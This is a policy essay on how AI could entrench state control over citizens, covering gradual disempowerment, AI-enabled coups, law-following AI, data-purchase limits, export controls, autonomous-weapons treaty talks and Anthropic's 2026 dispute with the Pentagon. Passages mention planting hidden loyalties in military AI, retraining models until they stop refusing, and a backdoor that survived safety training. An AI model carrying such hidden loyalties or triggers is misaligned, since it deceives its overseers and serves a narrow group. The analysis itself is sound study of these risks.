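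The harm from rulers tightening their control depends on how long that control lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people who would have lived another 40 years. The expected loss is 40 million years of life. Suppose AI also adds a 1 percent chance that rulers tighten their control over a billion people and make each year of their lives 5 percent worse. The expected loss is then equivalent to 500,000 years of life for every year the control lasts. It would have to last 80 years to do as much harm as the pandemic, which is longer than the 69 years the Soviet Union lasted. If control made each year of life 20 percent worse, it would do that much harm in 20 years.

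Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died, his enforcers deserted him or a foreign army defeated him. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could remove the first two weaknesses, because AI officials would not age and could keep the same goals indefinitely. They think an institution run this way could last for millions of years if most of the world's major powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. That condition would be hard to meet, and a single country with obedient AI might still fall to a foreign army, as Saddam Hussein's Iraq did in 2003 after surviving the revolts of 1991.

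Human extinction from a disease would be more permanent than any government. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave extinction from an engineered pathogen a median chance of 1 percent by 2100, while generalists with excellent forecasting records gave it 0.01 percent.

AI regulators have paid more attention to weapons than to governments' control of their own people. The EU's 2025 code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. State control of the population is not among them. But privacy lawyers, journalists and human rights groups have fought state surveillance for decades, while the treaty that bans biological weapons has had a support staff of only three or four. Few people, however, have worked on who should command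 automated police and soldiers, or on which orders those machines should be built to refuse.

The two dangers differ most in how easily governments could reduce them. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening the safeguards on AI models would bring the yearly risk of an epidemic back down from 1.5 to 0.4 percent. Nearly every government wants to prevent epidemics. But limits on surveillance and automated force have to bind the governments that would gain from breaking them, so such limits are most likely to work where courts and voters can already punish officials.

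Citizens can demand limits on automated police more effectively while the government still depends on human police, which is a reason to seek those limits early. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that some agreements to share power will be feasible only before AI starts to improve explosively.

Work on one danger can also make the other worse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if some technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, preventing it might require constant surveillance of everybody, which would make everybody easier to control. DNA screening carries much less of this risk because it checks only orders placed with a few companies.

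For anyone who mainly wants to prevent deaths in the next decade, AI-assisted pandemics deserve more attention than AI-assisted control. The best reason to work on limiting AI-assisted control is that the control might last a very long time, and limits that are easy to obtain today could be impossible later.

### Rulers who need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that the harm will be permanent. It argues that states serve human interests largely because they need people. States that failed to meet their people's basic needs eventually collapsed, but AI could remove even this limit. If AI does most of the work, it will also generate most of the tax revenue, and a state will lose less by neglecting its people.

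They also see human soldiers and police as a restraint on governments, because these forces can refuse orders and a government can't badly mistreat the part of the population they come from. Automation would weaken this restraint, and better surveillance might let the state stop unrest before it puts pressure on officials. Iran's crackdown in January 2026 suggests that a government can escape much of this restraint even without automation.

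Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push states to automate, since countries that rely on people may fall behind countries that rely on AI. This is much more plausible for armies and economies than for police, because keeping human riot police would not cause a country to lose a war. Governments should therefore find it easier to keep limits on automated force at home than on the battlefield.

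Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government that gets its revenue from oil has little reason to pay for schools, and they expect governments and companies that get theirs from AI to have little reason to invest in people. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls brought in about 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. If profits from AI replaced most wages, the government could collect much of its money from a few companies instead. In the bargaining models, such a large fall in people's value to their rulers could make an exploited population disposable.

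Oil is an imperfect guide, however. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make governments more authoritarian, although the political scientist Michael Ross and others disagree. Oman's sultan began spending oil money on schools and hospitals after 1970, but this exception is less reassuring because he was fighting a rebellion in the south at the time. If he spent the money because he feared rebellion, a ruler without that fear might have kept it.

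Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work and almost none can fight, but democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. People whose labour has lost its value can still have power if they can vote a government out. That power depends on the loser agreeing to leave, or on soldiers and police refusing to help him stay. Automated security forces might not refuse, so they matter even more if AI takes over most work and leaves people more dependent on their votes.

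In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined how a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state with obedient machines would not need to win over officers. An employee of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to someone into systems that an army later bought. A few people with sole access to the strongest AI could use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise worry that AI would let rulers stay in power with a smaller coalition.

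These writers disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about how the danger would arise. A coup needs a plotter, but gradual disempowerment could happen while everyone obeyed the law and each government was only trying to save money. In the gradual version, the rulers themselves may eventually lose control because they come to depend on AI systems they can't understand. Plotters run a related risk, because they would have to trust an AI army to hand over the country after seizing it.

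### Slower change and fewer mistakes

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of its effects. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In police work, this gap would make reading number plates much easier to automate than judging who is about to lead a revolt. To use AI, a police force would also have to rewrite its procedures and chain of command, and officers who expected to lose their jobs might object.

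Slow change protects subjects only if courts and parliaments adapt faster than the police. A dictator can order a new surveillance system without a vote, while a parliament may need years to limit one. Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They would probably support several of the same measures as people who expect much faster change.

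A different objection is that precise weapons reduce harm, so governments should want more of them. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state has a duty to use drones in a just war if they protect its soldiers without making its attacks less accurate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, since machines don't shoot out of fear or revenge. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman oppose a ban on autonomous weapons because it could prevent the development of ones that would spare civilians.

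The objection is strong where the alternative is worse violence, but a government dealing with its own citizens might otherwise have offered them a pay rise or a new clinic. As the attacks in Kherson showed, an accurate weapon spares civilians only if its operators want to spare them. A government can consistently want more precise weapons for its army and accept strict limits on using them against its own citizens.

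### Six proposals

Most proposals for limiting AI-assisted control aim either to keep some part of coercion expensive or to preserve something that subjects can bargain with.

| Proposal | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons at home | Human enforcers' ability to refuse |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The chance of refusal after machines replace enforcers |
| Several people must authorise force | The ruler's need for support within the winning coalition |
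| Limits on state purchase of personal data | The cost of finding out who did what |
| Export controls | The cost to foreign rulers of finding and reaching people |
| An economic stake for citizens | The ability to strike, leave or live without a ruler's favour |

In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but it reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry. Those robots would have had human operators, so a rule against full autonomy would not have covered them. But a few hundred loyal operators could do the work of thousands of police who might refuse orders. A limit on the number of armed machines each officer may control would therefore protect the ability of police to block orders by refusing them better than a ban on autonomy alone.

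*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents work for a government. This would be most useful against a leader who tried to cancel an election or ignore a court, and much less useful against a ruler who writes the laws. It also wouldn't reproduce the refusals of human enforcers that have nothing to do with law, such as when one recognises a cousin in the crowd.

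Machines would also refuse in a different pattern from people. If each of 10,000 police officers has a 10 percent chance of refusing to fire, about 1,000 will refuse, and the ruler has to worry about them every time. If 10,000 identical robots have the same 10 percent chance, either all of them refuse or none do. A ruler could find out in advance by testing one robot in a simulation, and could retrain the model if it refused. The proposal therefore depends on who can change the model. It also requires a way to find hidden loyalties, which is difficult. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training could fail to remove a secret trigger they had planted in a model.

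Requiring several people to authorise force would help prevent whoever commands the machines from taking power himself, the problem that Nepal's uprising exposed. Suppose that five officials must all approve an order, and that each would refuse an unlawful one 30 percent of the time. If they decide independently, only 17 percent of unlawful orders get through, compared with 70 percent if one official decides alone. But if any three of the five can approve an order, 84 percent get through, which is worse than with a single official. The officials also have to be independent, and five people whom the ruler appoints and can dismiss may all give the same answer.

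Limits on buying personal data would directly make organisers harder to identify, which is the protection that matters most to them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, points out that the American government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of every person's life. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

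A warrant requirement would make police justify each search to a judge, so they could no longer search everyone's records with little effort. It would not stop the government from using tax files, passports and other records it already holds. Rules that make agencies delete old records, or keep them separate, would do more to limit that use. They would also give some protection against a later government with a different idea of who is an enemy.

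Export controls can make coercion more expensive in countries whose rulers would never limit themselves, but the current controls have gaps. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to the Chinese surveillance companies Hikvision and SenseTime over abuses in Xinjiang. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, and bought more in years of unrest. American controls can't stop sales between two other countries unless the products need American parts. Controls on advanced chips, which Amodei supports, make it harder to train the strongest models but do less to prevent surveillance, because old chips and small models are enough to search phone records or recognise faces.

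Export controls also affect who leads in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to the best AI. Controls that kept AI out of dictatorships but left one company or one president in control of it would guard against foreign autocrats but make a coup at home easier.

Citizens could keep an economic stake through public ownership of AI companies, regular payments, or policies that favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor faced a budget shortfall and vetoed about half of the dividend, leaving each person with $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote against him, but people under a ruler who can't lose an election would have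 even less control over such payments, and fear of losing them might keep people from protesting. Shares or savings that the state can't easily take away would protect them better. If AI assists workers instead of replacing them, they can still strike, though in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model being useful doesn't help people who have nowhere else to go.

### Treaty talks and exemptions

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.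 The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

The states opposed to binding rules on autonomous weapons were in a minority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes in its total both governments that support such an instrument and those open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way on the last night of the conference. At two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, regards the result as a failure, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended it as significant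 progress. In a statement published as the conference was ending, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a binding protocol would probably not cover police. The convention applies to wars between states and to civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A government could therefore accept a ban and still use the same machines against a demonstration. The treaty on chemical weapons has a similar gap: it forbids tear gas in war but lets police use it. States that want stricter rules, which could include limits on police use, could negotiate them outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would probably not join this one.

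Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who uses it. Police who later use the same system for ordinary crime must follow the Act, but a government can avoid many of its restrictions by treating protesters as a threat to national security, unless a court stops it.

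The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, open for signature since September 2024, does not cover national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with human rights law and respect democratic institutions. That condition has some force in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. It does little to protect residents of countries without such a court.

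### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A company can still refuse to sell AI for uses that the law doesn't prohibit. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Defense Department but wanted its contracts to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". It had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the two limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that its product was essential.

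Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, however well it works. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and objected mainly that today's AI is too unreliable. That objection disappears as the technology improves. But for a population that depends on soldiers being able to refuse orders, a reliable autonomous weapon is more worrying than an unreliable one. Amodei came closer to this concern when he added that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be trusted to exercise the judgment that professional troops do.

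The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority worried that overly constrained AI might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation.

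*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority also found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Anthropic had said it wanted no part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The court's concern is understandable, because an army needs to know what its equipment will do. But the same reasoning counts against any AI that can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that treats possible refusal as a security risk will want to buy models that never refuse.

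Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

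A victory would make it safer for companies to refuse, but one company's refusal, like one officer's resignation, has little effect if others will do the job. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. If Congress wants to prevent mass domestic surveillance no matter which company provides the software, it will have to make the surveillance itself illegal.
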